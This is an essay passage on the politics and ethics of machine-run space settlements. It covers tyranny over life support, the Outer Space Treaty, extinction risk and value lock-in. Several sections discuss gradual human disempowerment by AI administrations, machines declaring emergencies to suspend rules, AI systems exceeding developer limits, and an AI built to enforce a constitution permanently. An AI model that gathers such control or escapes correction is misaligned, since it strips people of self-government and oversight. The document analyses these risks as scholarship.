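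A different remedy would be to give residents free passage to a self-governing town nearby. This would restore a good deal of their personal autonomy, and those who stayed would have weaker grounds for complaint. But it would work only if such a town existed and accepted everyone who wanted to come.

### Power over the air

People on the Moon or Mars would depend completely on whoever runs the equipment that makes their breathable air, liquid water and food. Cockell argues that this dependence makes tyranny more likely, no matter who is in charge. Residents would have to accept inspections and safety rules that would seem intrusive on Earth, and they couldn't flee if the rules became oppressive. Settlers might escape the "external tyranny" of invading armies, only to suffer a worse "internal tyranny" in their own small community.

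A settlement can control its members strictly without a dictator. Cockell quotes the historian Renée Fossett's account of how Inuit communities in the High Arctic kept people cooperative through ridicule and ostracism and, in extreme cases, abandonment or execution. Neighbours in a space habitat might police each other just as hard, because one careless person can kill the rest.

Another problem is knowing which rules the environment demands. Cockell says settlers who compare their lives with life on Earth might mistake a necessary rule for despotism. A despot would benefit more from the opposite mistake, in which settlers accept a despotic rule as necessary. Baxter's chapter discusses Tom Godwin's story "The Cold Equations" (1954), in which a pilot has to eject a girl who stowed away, because his ship doesn't carry enough fuel for her extra weight. The critic Paul Kincaid objects that human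 choices killed her. People sent out a ship with almost no margin and, as Baxter remarks, guarded its door with only a sign. Blaming physics makes their decisions look unavoidable. In the managed town, only the machines might know whether a curfew saves oxygen or just prevents meetings.

A human ruler could use the same excuse. Reed (2019), in *Extraterrestrial dictatorship or democracy?*, expects authoritarian relations to develop in space when private companies use robots and algorithms to make the air and water. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that space firms could gradually take on the functions of a government, as chartered companies did in the colonial era. The East India Company, for example, began as a trading business and ended up governing millions of people.

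Being human does not make a tyrant who controls the oxygen any better than a machine that does, and he may well be worse, since he can be vain, vindictive or greedy. But he has some weaknesses that the residents can use. He will die one day, and until then he needs guards and technicians who might refuse to obey him. A machine administration doesn't depend on human guards and technicians, and neither does a tyrant who uses machines for those jobs.

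Cockell calls his practical suggestions "freedom engineering". In an interview for Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he recommends spreading oxygen production among many sites and several methods, including greenhouses, so that nobody can monopolise it. He would also limit the cameras and microphones that check a habitat for damage, because a government could use them to spy on residents. Residents chosen by lot might attend meetings about oxygen and publish reports on them. He admits that a determined despot with enough support could still overcome these measures.

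Much of this would also protect the town against breakdowns, so the extra cost might be modest, though it may still be too much for the first settlers. *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency* notes that one large oxygen plant may serve a small colony more efficiently than several small ones, and that spare equipment has to travel from Earth. The essay also warns that one authority can control a scattered network. Twenty oxygen plants run by one administration leave the residents no freer than one plant would. A better test is whether a neighbourhood of five hundred people could defy the administration for a month without losing its oxygen supply.

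In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, Cockell argues that settlers would need so many laws and political safeguards to stay free that the safeguards themselves might become a kind of despotism. Cockell (2022), writing about his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, says that central organisation is unavoidable in space settlements and does a lot of good. He doesn't conclude that tyranny is inevitable, but says planners should assume it will emerge so that they prepare for it.

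### Losing control without a coup

The robot-built town begins with an elected council in charge, but it could turn into the managed town without anyone intending it. *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the conference version of a paper better known as "Gradual Disempowerment", describes how something similar might happen to humanity as a whole.

Governments and companies now need people to work, pay taxes and fight. This gives institutions a reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content, and gives people some bargaining power. As machines take over the work, institutions lose that reason. Losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture also reinforce one another, because money influences politics and culture, and both affect how people spend it. People could lose their influence even if no machine ever tried to seize power. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this loss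 could become effectively irreversible.

People could lose control of the robot-built town even if its residents still vote every four years. The loss might begin with the mine. If robots dig the ore and the ore pays for everything, the council no longer depends on the residents' labour or taxes. The machines' recommendations are usually better than the council's own ideas, so it accepts them with less and less debate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the later stages, in which human deliberation comes to look slow and expensive, institutions delegate more, and people lose the skills to challenge the machines and eventually can't take back control.

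*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this probably wouldn't leave everyone powerless. Its writer expects the owners of the machines and the heads of governments to keep their power, because they would have honest AI advisers to warn them and every reason to listen. He thinks it much more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all the power, as the mine's owner would in the town. He guesses that outcomes in which aligned AI leaves everybody powerless are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or catastrophe from misaligned AI.

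*Also very rough response*, a discussion of those notes, includes a reply from the paper's side that formal power often stops being real power. The British state does much of its work in the King's name, including collecting taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but he has little say in any of it. Another participant objects that kings didn't give up their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

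That objection fits the historical record, and it suggests that powerful people would notice and fight, which makes a gentle, universal decline less likely. It is less comforting for ordinary residents, because if the mine's owner fights the machines and wins, the residents will have a human ruler but still no self-government.

Another objection is that the theory leaves out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, even though people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change direction. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can decide whether to go through. On Earth this seems a serious gap in the theory. In a sealed town of ten thousand, people could organise resistance quickly, but they would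 still depend for air on the machines they were resisting.

People in a settlement run by machines might lose control slowly enough to deal with the problem as it appears. But while the founders might notice what they were giving up, their grandchildren would never have known anything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that dependence or temporary delegation doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment unless people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A town could test whether it still had such means by running itself without the machine administration for a week each year.

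All of this could happen even if the machines behaved as intended, and the leading AI systems of late 2026 don't reliably stay within the limits their developers set.

### Beyond the reach of Earth

The farther a settlement is from Earth, the less people on Earth can do to correct its machines. Even on Mars, machines would have to deal with emergencies by themselves, because a leak would need fixing before an answer could arrive from Earth. *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency* therefore argues that people should approve emergency powers in advance and be able to challenge what counts as an emergency. Otherwise machines could suspend the ordinary rules by declaring an emergency.

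Even ordinary decisions in a settlement around another star couldn't wait for Earth. If a twenty-year-old in a town orbiting Tau Ceti, about twelve light-years away, asked Earth to overrule the administration, she would be at least forty-four when she got an answer.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, suggests protecting settlers from tyranny through outside institutions, perhaps starting with a World Space Agency and ending with a federation of planets that leaves local matters to local people. That might work within the solar system, but a federal court twenty-four years away could do little to help settlers who were short of air.

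Human direction at such distances has to come from the settlement's residents or from instructions people gave before launch. Residents who govern themselves clearly qualify, but it is doubtful that instructions fixed at launch do, because expansion is human-directed only if people can still change its aims or stop it.

Economists point out that nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen, so a lot depends on who has the right to decide the cases it leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* applies this idea to organisations. It also applies to a machine light-years from anyone, which will have to decide those cases itself. If its builders told it never to settle a world with life and it finds some odd chemistry that might be alive, it has to decide what they meant. Longer instructions would leave fewer gaps, but they might make the machine worse at handling surprises.

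The builders of an uninhabited factory at Tau Ceti could keep the power to stop it by designing it to shut down unless it kept receiving a permission signal from Earth. If people stopped sending the signal, the factory would stop twelve years later, provided the design still worked. The same device in an inhabited town would be monstrous, because everyone's life would depend on a transmitter they didn't control.

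Instructions fixed at launch raise a further problem once a settlement has residents. If the residents can amend the founders' rules, the rules are an ordinary constitution. If machines enforce the rules and nobody can amend them, the residents are governed by people who may have been dead for centuries. The settlement would be human-directed in the sense that humans chose its aims, but that would not help the residents who have to live with them.

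### What "continuing supervision" requires

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the main law on the subject, makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. This requirement was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in.

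The treaty doesn't define "continuing supervision", and its drafters weren't thinking of machines that run towns. The phrase could require more or less of a government:

| What the state must do | Factory on the Moon | Town on Mars | Probe at Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|
| License the mission and read its reports | Easy | Easy | Possible, but each report is twelve years old |
| Check what the machines are doing | Possible, if the operator shares its data | Possible, with a short delay | Possible only for what they did twelve years ago |
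| Make the machines change course or stop | Possible within seconds, if they obey | Possible within the hour, if they obey | Impossible for at least twelve years |

Licensing a mission is "authorization", so supervision presumably means something more. If it means being able to intervene, no state could properly allow a company to launch a probe that would accept no commands after launch. The rule covers only private activities, so it would not apply to a government's own probe, though the government would still be responsible for it.

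The Space Review's essay on AI explorers says that mission controllers increasingly monitor their machines rather than direct them, and raises the question of who is responsible when a machine decides. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty clearly makes a state responsible to other states for its national activities in space, even if no human made the decision. But the state may not supervise those activities strictly. *Outsourcing the final frontier* argues that competing governments come to depend on their leading space companies and so have a reason to be lenient with them, and that reform tends to come only after a crisis.

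However, a government on Earth could inspect the managed town every day and have full power to stop its machines without giving the residents a vote. The treaty could even limit self-government in the robot-built town. If a private company founded it, some state would have to keep supervising it, and the state that had registered the habitat would keep jurisdiction over it. The residents couldn't easily escape this by declaring their own state, because Article II forbids nations to claim territory in space.

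## What human involvement does to survival and scale

A space settlement whose residents have no vote could still keep the human species alive if everyone on Earth died. Many people who want to settle space care more about that survival than about wonder, achievement or self-government. Others look further ahead, to how far civilisation could spread and how many good lives it could contain. Human involvement might help or hinder either aim.

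### A second home

The usual argument about survival, as Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets it out, runs roughly like this:

1. A disaster can end humanity or its civilisation only if it strikes every separate group of people.
2. If the groups are independent, so that a disaster for one needn't be a disaster for the others, a disaster is far less likely to strike them all.
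3. Settling space would make the groups independent.
4. So settling space would make humanity's end far less likely.

Settling space protects humanity only against disasters that don't reach every settlement. Suppose Earth has a 10 per cent chance of ruin in some century, and a town on Mars has the same chance independently. The chance of losing both is then 1 per cent. But if half of Earth's risk comes from disasters that would also reach Mars, the chance of losing both is at least 5 per cent. An asteroid that hit Earth wouldn't damage Mars, but a hostile AI able to overwhelm Earth would probably reach every settlement, a point Gottlieb takes from the philosopher Toby Ord.

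The town on Mars would also have to manage without Earth. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build. Jordan Stone remarks in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that few of the disasters people have in mind would make Earth a worse place to live than Mars. After a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, Earth would still have air, water and the gravity human bodies are used to. A settlement elsewhere would help most if a disaster killed the people on Earth but left the planet usable, because settlers could then come back.

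Keith Abney wants to leave space to robots, but he makes one exception, for human survival. He thinks robots alone could prevent many disasters, for example by watching for asteroids and deflecting them, but an asteroid could still hit Earth. If we have a duty to prevent our extinction, he argues, we have a duty to move at least some people off Earth.

Abney also thinks we should hurry, as Danaher explains in Philosophical Disquisitions, and he bases this on a rule from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If you observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Abney dates humanity's time as an interstellar species from August 2012, when the Voyager 1 probe left the solar system. In 2019, after seven years, the rule gave us between 66 days and 273 more years. After fourteen years, it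 gives us between about 131 days and 546 years, though our safety hasn't changed and we have only survived longer. Voyager will also keep coasting whether or not anyone is alive on Earth, so its age is an odd basis for estimating how long we will last, and the second-home argument is stronger without it.

The philosopher James Schwartz and his coauthors point out that a second home in space would directly benefit the settlers and their descendants, while everyone on Earth would still die in a catastrophe. In *We the Living*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) replies that nobody asks "a lifeboat for whom?" during a shipwreck. He also compares settlement to the eradication of smallpox, which people in 1970s Chicago could support even though the remaining cases were in places such as Somalia and Bangladesh.

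The comparison isn't quite fair, because smallpox could have returned to Chicago, so eradication protected people there too. Schwartz and his colleagues are right that a Martian town can't protect anyone who dies on Earth, but that counts against a second home only if survival matters solely for the sake of people alive when disaster strikes. Frick's view that humanity has final value is one reason to think survival matters for more than their sake.

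The cost is harder to dismiss. If the budget for reducing extinction risk is fixed, a town on Mars would take money from vaccines and asteroid surveys, which may be better uses of it. Ord replies, and Gottlieb repeats, that much of the money would come from outside that budget because space inspires people.

### Whether anyone has to travel

For the species to survive, people must live in the second home, but they don't have to build or govern it. The robot-built town would protect the species as well as the crewed town, and probably better, since machines could stock it with years of spare parts before anyone arrived. The managed town would also work, as long as its machines kept running. A supervised outpost could deflect an asteroid, but it couldn't replace the people killed if one hit Earth. An AI civilisation might outlast us, but it would have no humans in it.

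People needn't make the journey themselves. Hein and Baxter's Founder probe would prepare a habitat at another star, and people could then follow in a "world ship", a vessel in which generations live and die on the way. A world ship would be extremely expensive, so they also describe alternatives. The probe could carry frozen embryos, or it could make embryos from genetic data that it carried or received from Earth by radio after arriving. Machines that turn digital data into DNA already exist, though the first was extremely inefficient.

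The machines would then have to bring up the first generation. Earlier writers suggested android parents with good language skills. Hein and Baxter suspect that we'd need to understand much better what adults give to children before we could replace the adults. The probe would also have to supply the microbes that human bodies depend on. Hein and Baxter discuss a speculation about infants who grow up without adults. A group of deaf children in Nicaragua who invented a sign language in the 1970s offer some support for it, but they are weak evidence because they had adults to feed and house them. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicts that infants without adults would develop pathologically and die out.

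The builders would also have to decide what the machines should teach the children, including whether to give them a religion or a political outlook. Whatever the builders chose, the children would start life in something like the managed town, and as adults they would govern themselves only if the machines handed over power.

A robot's main advantage on Mars is that it doesn't need air, which wouldn't help it rear children. This answers *The nutshell kings* (Ćirković, 2022), which mocks the idea that robots are better at exploring space by asking why such capable machines aren't also better at rearing children, composing operas and making political decisions. A Founder, however, would need to be good at both exploring space and rearing children. Nobody could properly test its child-rearing without letting it raise real children, which would be hard to justify while adults can make the trip.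 Abney's exception therefore holds for the Moon and Mars. Living travellers might need a world ship to reach other stars, so a Founder could be the only affordable way to put people there.

### How many homes are safe

Stone thinks that even if two homes are safer than one, a million are not necessarily safer still. Spreading through space protects people from disasters confined to one planet, such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars, and spreading further protects them from exploding stars. But some disasters might spread by themselves, in which case every additional settlement is another place where one could start.

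His clearest example is a self-replicating probe that someone has designed to seek out and destroy civilisations. He also considers vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop into a more stable state and a bubble of destruction would grow at the speed of light. Strange matter, another hypothetical danger, might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone gives probabilities for ten threats, which he calls his "best guesses". These are the five he considers most likely to be real:

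| Threat | Stone's guess that it could really happen | Stone's guess that it would end a galactic civilisation if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

Nobody has data that could confirm or correct these numbers. His argument requires only that one of the threats is real and that a very large number of independent groups are able to cause it.

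An invented example shows how the two effects of spreading combine. Suppose that in each century every settlement has a 10 per cent chance of a local disaster, independently of the others. Each also has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. With *n* settlements, the chance that everyone dies in a given century is roughly

0.1ⁿ + *n*/1,000,000

as long as *n* is well below a million.

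| Settlements | Chance that everyone dies in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | about 10% |

In this example, humanity is safest with six settlements. With a hundred thousand, it is in about as much danger as with one. Different assumptions would change the safest number, but there will be a safest number as long as the chance of starting a disaster that reaches every settlement is above zero. The second-home argument is therefore a good argument for a few settlements, but it may count against very many.

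Human direction could increase the risk that some group does something terrible, since each of a hundred thousand self-governing towns might do so. Machines that all followed one plan might be more like a single group, though a mistake in the plan would affect all of them at once.

Stone proposes a system of government that travels with the settlers or ahead of them. It would have to know every way to cause a galactic disaster, watch anyone who might be attempting one, and be able to stop them. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or evade. Stone compares these requirements to a description of God, thinks they may call for a superintelligence, and admits that the result sounds authoritarian. He wants people to delay interstellar settlement until they have such a system or a better idea, and he also considers not settling the galaxy at all.

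Ćirković largely dismisses fears of this kind. Replying to an earlier writer, he says there is no sign that weapons able to destroy a galaxy are physically possible, while humans already have weapons that could ruin the only planet they live on. That is a fair answer to fears about vacuum decay and strange matter, but it is less convincing about self-replicating probes, which need no new physics. The danger from probes depends largely on whether a star system could defend itself against them. Stone thinks attackers would win, but says that most people he has discussed it with disagree. If they are right, a hostile probe might destroy a few settlements and get no further.

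A crowded solar system would contain many dangerous people too, but one government could at least try to watch them. Gottlieb reports an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can't hold its territory together if a one-way message across it takes more than about three months. A message to Mars would arrive well within that limit, but one to even the nearest star would take far longer.

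### Whether the future is worth protecting

All of this assumes that survival is good. Gottlieb thinks whether it is good depends on how much happiness and suffering the future will contain, and on how much each should count. He uses a thought experiment from David Althaus. You can create a world in which *x* people live in a kind and intelligent utopia while 100 others suffer extremely. How large must *x* be before you would create it?

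Someone might think the future is good on balance only if it has at least a hundred happy people for each person in agony. If she expects only fifty, she should think the future bad on balance, and she has more reason to reduce future suffering than to make sure there is a future. Someone who requires only ten can want humanity to last as long as possible, even with the same forecast.

Gottlieb then considers six dangers that the political scientist Daniel Deudney expects from settling space: worse wars, asteroids used as weapons, looser limits on dangerous technology, tyranny, settlers who become alien to each other, and hazards nobody has foreseen. He usually replies by comparing them with what would happen if everyone stayed on Earth. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards a city, but people will want that technology even if they stay on Earth, and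 bases around the solar system could reach a threatening asteroid sooner. He takes more seriously the possibility that distant settlers will develop very different values and go to war. If pressed, he would favour settling space, but without much confidence.

Gottlieb counts the welfare of anything conscious, human or not, though he allows that some beings' welfare may matter more. On this view, keeping humans alive matters mainly because their lives can go well, and because we know more about how to make human lives go well than machines' lives.

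### What a thousand-year wait would cost

People who want to deliberate before expanding will take longer than machines that start immediately. Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the standard attempt to quantify the loss from such delays. He estimates that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay loses about 10¹⁴ potential human lives. A thousand-year delay would lose around 3 × 10²⁴.

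That sounds like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of what they could support, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly everything. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The cost of a thousand-year wait follows from that:

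- One percentage point of the future's expected value is worth at least 10 million years.
- All of it, a hundred percentage points, is worth at least 1 billion years.
- A wait of 1,000 years therefore costs at most 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one millionth.

A thousand years of deliberation would be worth the wait if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than one in a million. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also suggests that waiting loses little. It estimates that the expansion of the universe carries about one part in five billion of the galaxies out of our reach each year, or one part in five million over a thousand years.

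The calculation covers only the time lost, but people might also die out while they wait. Gottlieb cites research suggesting that humanity could expect to last another 87,000 years if it faced only natural dangers. At that rate, the chance of extinction during a thousand-year wait is a little over 1 per cent, more than ten thousand times the loss from the delay itself. The dangers we create ourselves are probably worse. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

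The risk of waiting depends on what people do in the meantime. Staying entirely on Earth for a thousand years could be very dangerous. Building a few towns elsewhere in the solar system, while holding back from the stars, would provide a second home and still leave time to deliberate.

Ćirković compares calls for delay to putting off action on climate change, and complains that nobody says how long a delay would be enough. Bostrom's calculation suggests that people should keep waiting as long as another thousand years would reduce the total risk, including the risk of waiting, by more than one in a million. Nobody can measure risk that finely, but the rule at least shows that the two sides should be arguing about whether waiting longer would reduce the total risk.

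### What a crew's pace would cost

A permanent limit on speed, by contrast, would put some distant galaxies out of reach for ever, because the expansion of space is accelerating. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how many galaxies a spacecraft could reach if it left at a given speed and coasted. The last column below uses the standard formula for kinetic energy and leaves out the fuel for braking.

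| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Share of the number at 99% | Energy per kilogram, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 3% | 1 |
| 80% | 762 million | 18% | 4 times |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 100% | 39 times |

Halving a craft's speed cuts the number of galaxies it can reach by far more than half. A slower craft travels less far in every direction, so the volume it can reach shrinks much faster than the distance does. A coasting craft also slows relative to the galaxies around it as space expands.

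If value is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, always travelling at 50 per cent of light speed yields 97 per cent less value than travelling at 99 per cent of light speed. On Bostrom's scale, that loss is as bad as a delay of at least 970 million years.

Crewed ships could in principle travel as fast as automated ones, but they are heavy because they must carry food, air, shielding and living space, and the energy needed to reach any given speed rises in proportion to weight. Automated ships can be heavy too. Hein and Baxter estimate that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes with the technology of the 2050s. But machines, unlike people, could become much smaller.

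Within our own galaxy, travelling at a crew's slower pace only delays settlement. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 200,000 years at half the speed of light and about 101,000 years at 99 per cent. The extra 99,000 years mean a loss of about one part in ten thousand. Even at 1 per cent of light speed, the crossing takes 10 million years, and the loss is about one percentage point. Requiring living people to travel to every new settlement sacrifices rather little in the Milky Way but nearly everything beyond the nearest groups of galaxies.

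Sending machines first and people later could avoid much of this loss, but it matters how the people get there. A crew that follows the machines at half the speed of light can still reach only 116 million galaxies, however early the machines arrived at the rest. To put people in the others, the machines would have to carry embryos or genetic data, or receive the data by radio. The fast probes would in effect be Founders, and the settlers would have no human parents to bring them up. (Who should own the star systems that such machines reach is a further question.)

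Those settlements would be much too far away for people on Earth to direct, so they could be human-directed only if the machines left the important decisions to the first generation of settlers. That would take some time at each site but wouldn't reduce the number of galaxies settled.

### Better lives or more of them

These sums add up welfare as the total view does. From that view, the philosopher Derek Parfit drew what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives only just worth living ranks higher.

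Suppose that one world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, for a total of 1 trillion. A second world has 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, perhaps because they have little in their lives except muzak and potatoes, to use Parfit's example. On the total view, the second world is better because its total is 2 trillion. Most people find this very hard to accept.

Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, accuses MacAskill and other expansion advocates of embracing this conclusion. He says they are so impressed by the number of people space could hold, 10⁵⁸ on one estimate, that they hardly ask what those people's lives would be like. Tabas doubts the lives would be good. Some advocates expect settlers to give up their bodies, and others imagine uploaded minds in swarms of tiny robots. He doesn't object to settling space as such, but he wants its supporters to show that it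 would give a good quality of life to mortal, vulnerable beings like us.

Part of his charge is mistaken. He says the case for expansion would still hold if all those future people lived "the worst lives imaginable". On the total view, a life not worth living subtracts from total value, so a galaxy full of such lives would be far worse than an empty one. In the passage he quotes, MacAskill also calls expansion important only if it produces a flourishing society.

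The total view implies that enough drab lives outweigh a smaller number of splendid ones. It could also require people today to make great sacrifices for settlers who may never exist. In a case Gottlieb discusses, 10 billion people live on Earth about as well as people do now, 2 billion live on Venus with chronic breathing problems, and half a million live on Mars with weak bones and radiation damage. He says most reasonable theories imply that this is better than having only the people on Earth, as long as the settlers' lives are worth living. Tabas would presumably ask why anyone should set out to create such a situation.

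Gottlieb has two replies to the Repugnant Conclusion. The first is that our intuitions about such enormous populations may not be trustworthy. The second is that philosophers have proved that every way of ranking populations violates some principles that seem compelling. For example, ranking populations by average welfare implies that it can be better to add a few people in misery than a larger number whose lives are good but below average.

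He also argues that the stakes are enormous even without the total view, because most of the people who affect the average are still to come. This is a reason to care about the quality of the future but not its size. If everyone is equally happy, the average is the same in one galaxy as in four billion, so a crew's slow pace doesn't lower it. On a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so people who never exist lose nothing by not existing. The second home would then matter only to the extent that people who exist anyway benefit from it or care about it.

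The case for survival is much stronger than the case for speed, because someone can reject the total view and still want humanity to last, as Frick does. The 97 per cent loss matters only to someone who thinks more galaxies of good lives are better than fewer.

### Civilisations that stay close to home

Perhaps an advanced civilisation wouldn't want those galaxies. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps expanding and using more resources, with a "city-state", which stays around one star, or a few, and concentrates on using what it has as well as possible. He thinks most advanced civilisations will resemble the city-state.

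Ćirković's main reason is that advanced civilisations would have lost the biological motives for expansion. Living things spread because natural selection favoured those that did, but he expects advanced civilisations to consist of uploaded minds, robots or something stranger, with no genes to pass on and no predators to escape. They also would not soon run short of energy. Stars turn less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy, and he says the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much.

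Expansion also has drawbacks. A larger civilisation is less efficient because signals take longer to cross it. Settlers might destroy alien life. The forces a civilisation builds to conquer other worlds could turn on its own citizens. Ćirković adds that astronomers have seen no galactic empires, though he accepts that this doesn't prove much, since intelligent life may be rare.

Most of this is a prediction about what civilisations will do. It doesn't show that staying small is better, and someone who accepts the total view could agree with the prediction and regret the outcome. Efficiency doesn't remove the reason to expand, because if a civilisation learns to support ten times as many good lives around each star, ten times as many lives never happen for every star it leaves alone. The prediction also has to hold for nearly everyone, since a single group that launches self-replicating probes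 would start the expansion whatever the rest prefer.

The ethical and political points are better reasons to stay small. The worry about alien life would rule out only the worlds that have it, leaving many others open. The worry about conquest applies more generally, but Ćirković himself claims only a slight advantage for the city-state, because tyranny could arise there too.

By 2022 he was defending human settlement and attacking its critics. This is consistent with his earlier position if the settlements are in the solar system, and he does recommend asteroids and artificial habitats as alternatives to Mars. But he also writes of dreams that "belong to the entire universe", which sounds much more like the empire-state.

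Half a dozen well-separated towns in one city-state would be close to the safest number in the invented example. The city-state would still be exposed to anything that could destroy a whole planetary system. Ćirković largely sets this problem aside by defining advanced civilisations as immune to most existential risks. If he is right that they could achieve such immunity, a compact civilisation would be easier for people to control. A signal from Earth reaches Neptune in about four hours, so people could correct any machine in the solar system on the day it went wrong.

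## Whether human direction keeps the long-run future open

One argument for keeping people in charge of expansion is that later generations could then change course. People can correct a machine's mistake only if they recognise it while they still have the power to act, and some mistakes take a very long time to recognise. Slavery lasted for thousands of years before most countries abolished it, and a civilisation that had already spread to the stars with slavery in its laws might have been much harder to reform. Whether the argument works depends on what could stop later generations from changing course.

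### Lock-in and path-dependence

The usual word for losing that freedom is "lock-in". MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought takes its definition from "AGI and Lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if:

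- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, there is much less uncertainty, because far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial chance.

Suppose ten religions each have a 10 per cent chance of being the main religion on Mars in a million years. Then a war leaves two of them with a 50 per cent chance each and the others with almost none. The war is a lock-in event, even though nobody knows which of the two will win.

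MacAskill thinks this is the best definition, but he finds the term awkward. "Locked in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but a dictator could rule for a million years while remaining free to resign at any time. A society can also be stuck in a pattern while it keeps changing, as an economy might swing between boom and bust forever. If either America or China came to dominate the world, the long-run future could depend on which of them did, even if its government later changed beyond recognition.

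MacAskill therefore prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence". An event has this kind of effect if it could easily have gone otherwise, if its consequences last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and if they predictably make the future better or worse. Path-dependence of this kind comes in degrees. He guesses that the variance in how good the future will be (a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

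MacAskill once compared today's society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the claims behind this picture contentious, including the idea that societies start out easy to shape and later become rigid. Empires and churches that were meant to last for ever have fallen or changed, which gives the critics some support. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably before it settles. Past rulers lost control partly because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't build institutions that would carry out their wishes faithfully. He expects new technology to remove all three limits.

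### A constitution with a machine to enforce it

Suppose a single government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. MacAskill, following Finnveden and his colleagues, describes how it could use AI to do this:

1. The government trains an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AI the means of enforcement. The AI might run the country itself, or every police and military robot might follow the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AI, and look out for anyone building disloyal robots.
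3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. From time to time it loads an original copy to check the working systems, whose goals may have shifted as they learned.

MacAskill says the last step would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, whereas Americans today have to ask the Supreme Court.

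Keeping several copies can make accidental change extremely unlikely. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a century, independently of the rest, and at the end of each century the machines repair any copy that differs from the majority. With five copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same century is about one in 100,000. With eleven, it is about one in two billion.

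But these checks can't catch a mistake in the original. If the first AI misunderstood the constitution, all the copies will share the misunderstanding, and the check in step 4 will confirm it. The original would also be badly out of date. It would need a long briefing before it could rule on new questions such as the rights of digital minds, and whoever gave the briefing would influence the answer. Engineers also can't yet carry out the first step, because they can't make leading AI systems stay reliably within set limits.

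The method doesn't require a world government. One country could use it at home, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's robots would obey. It would also suit expansion into space, because every ship could carry a copy of the enforcer. Distance normally loosens a government's hold on its settlers, but it would matter much less if each new town had a copy.

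### Star systems that nobody can take

The second mechanism needs no constitution. In a defence-dominant world, holding territory is much easier than taking it, and the first division of the stars could then last indefinitely:

1. A group reaches an empty star system and builds defences there.
2. A rival who arrives later would have to spend far more on an attack than the group spends on defence, and perhaps more than the system is worth.
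3. The rival doesn't attack, so the group keeps the system for as long as it likes, unless it sells the system or gives it away.
4. Once every system has an owner, the final distribution depends mostly on who got what at the start.

Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage on Earth only until someone invented a way around them. MacAskill thinks a defensive advantage could be permanent once there is nothing important left to invent.

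The most detailed argument that defenders would win concerns a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by one civilisation. Wiblin (2026) explains the argument, which comes from an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The attacker has three kinds of weapon, including lasers and projectiles that travel at close to the speed of light. Lasers would arrive without warning, and on Wiblin's figures could destroy a planet like Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moves unpredictably is nearly impossible to hit. The projectiles can steer towards a target, but the defender may have about a quarter of a million years' warning and only needs to push them slightly off course.

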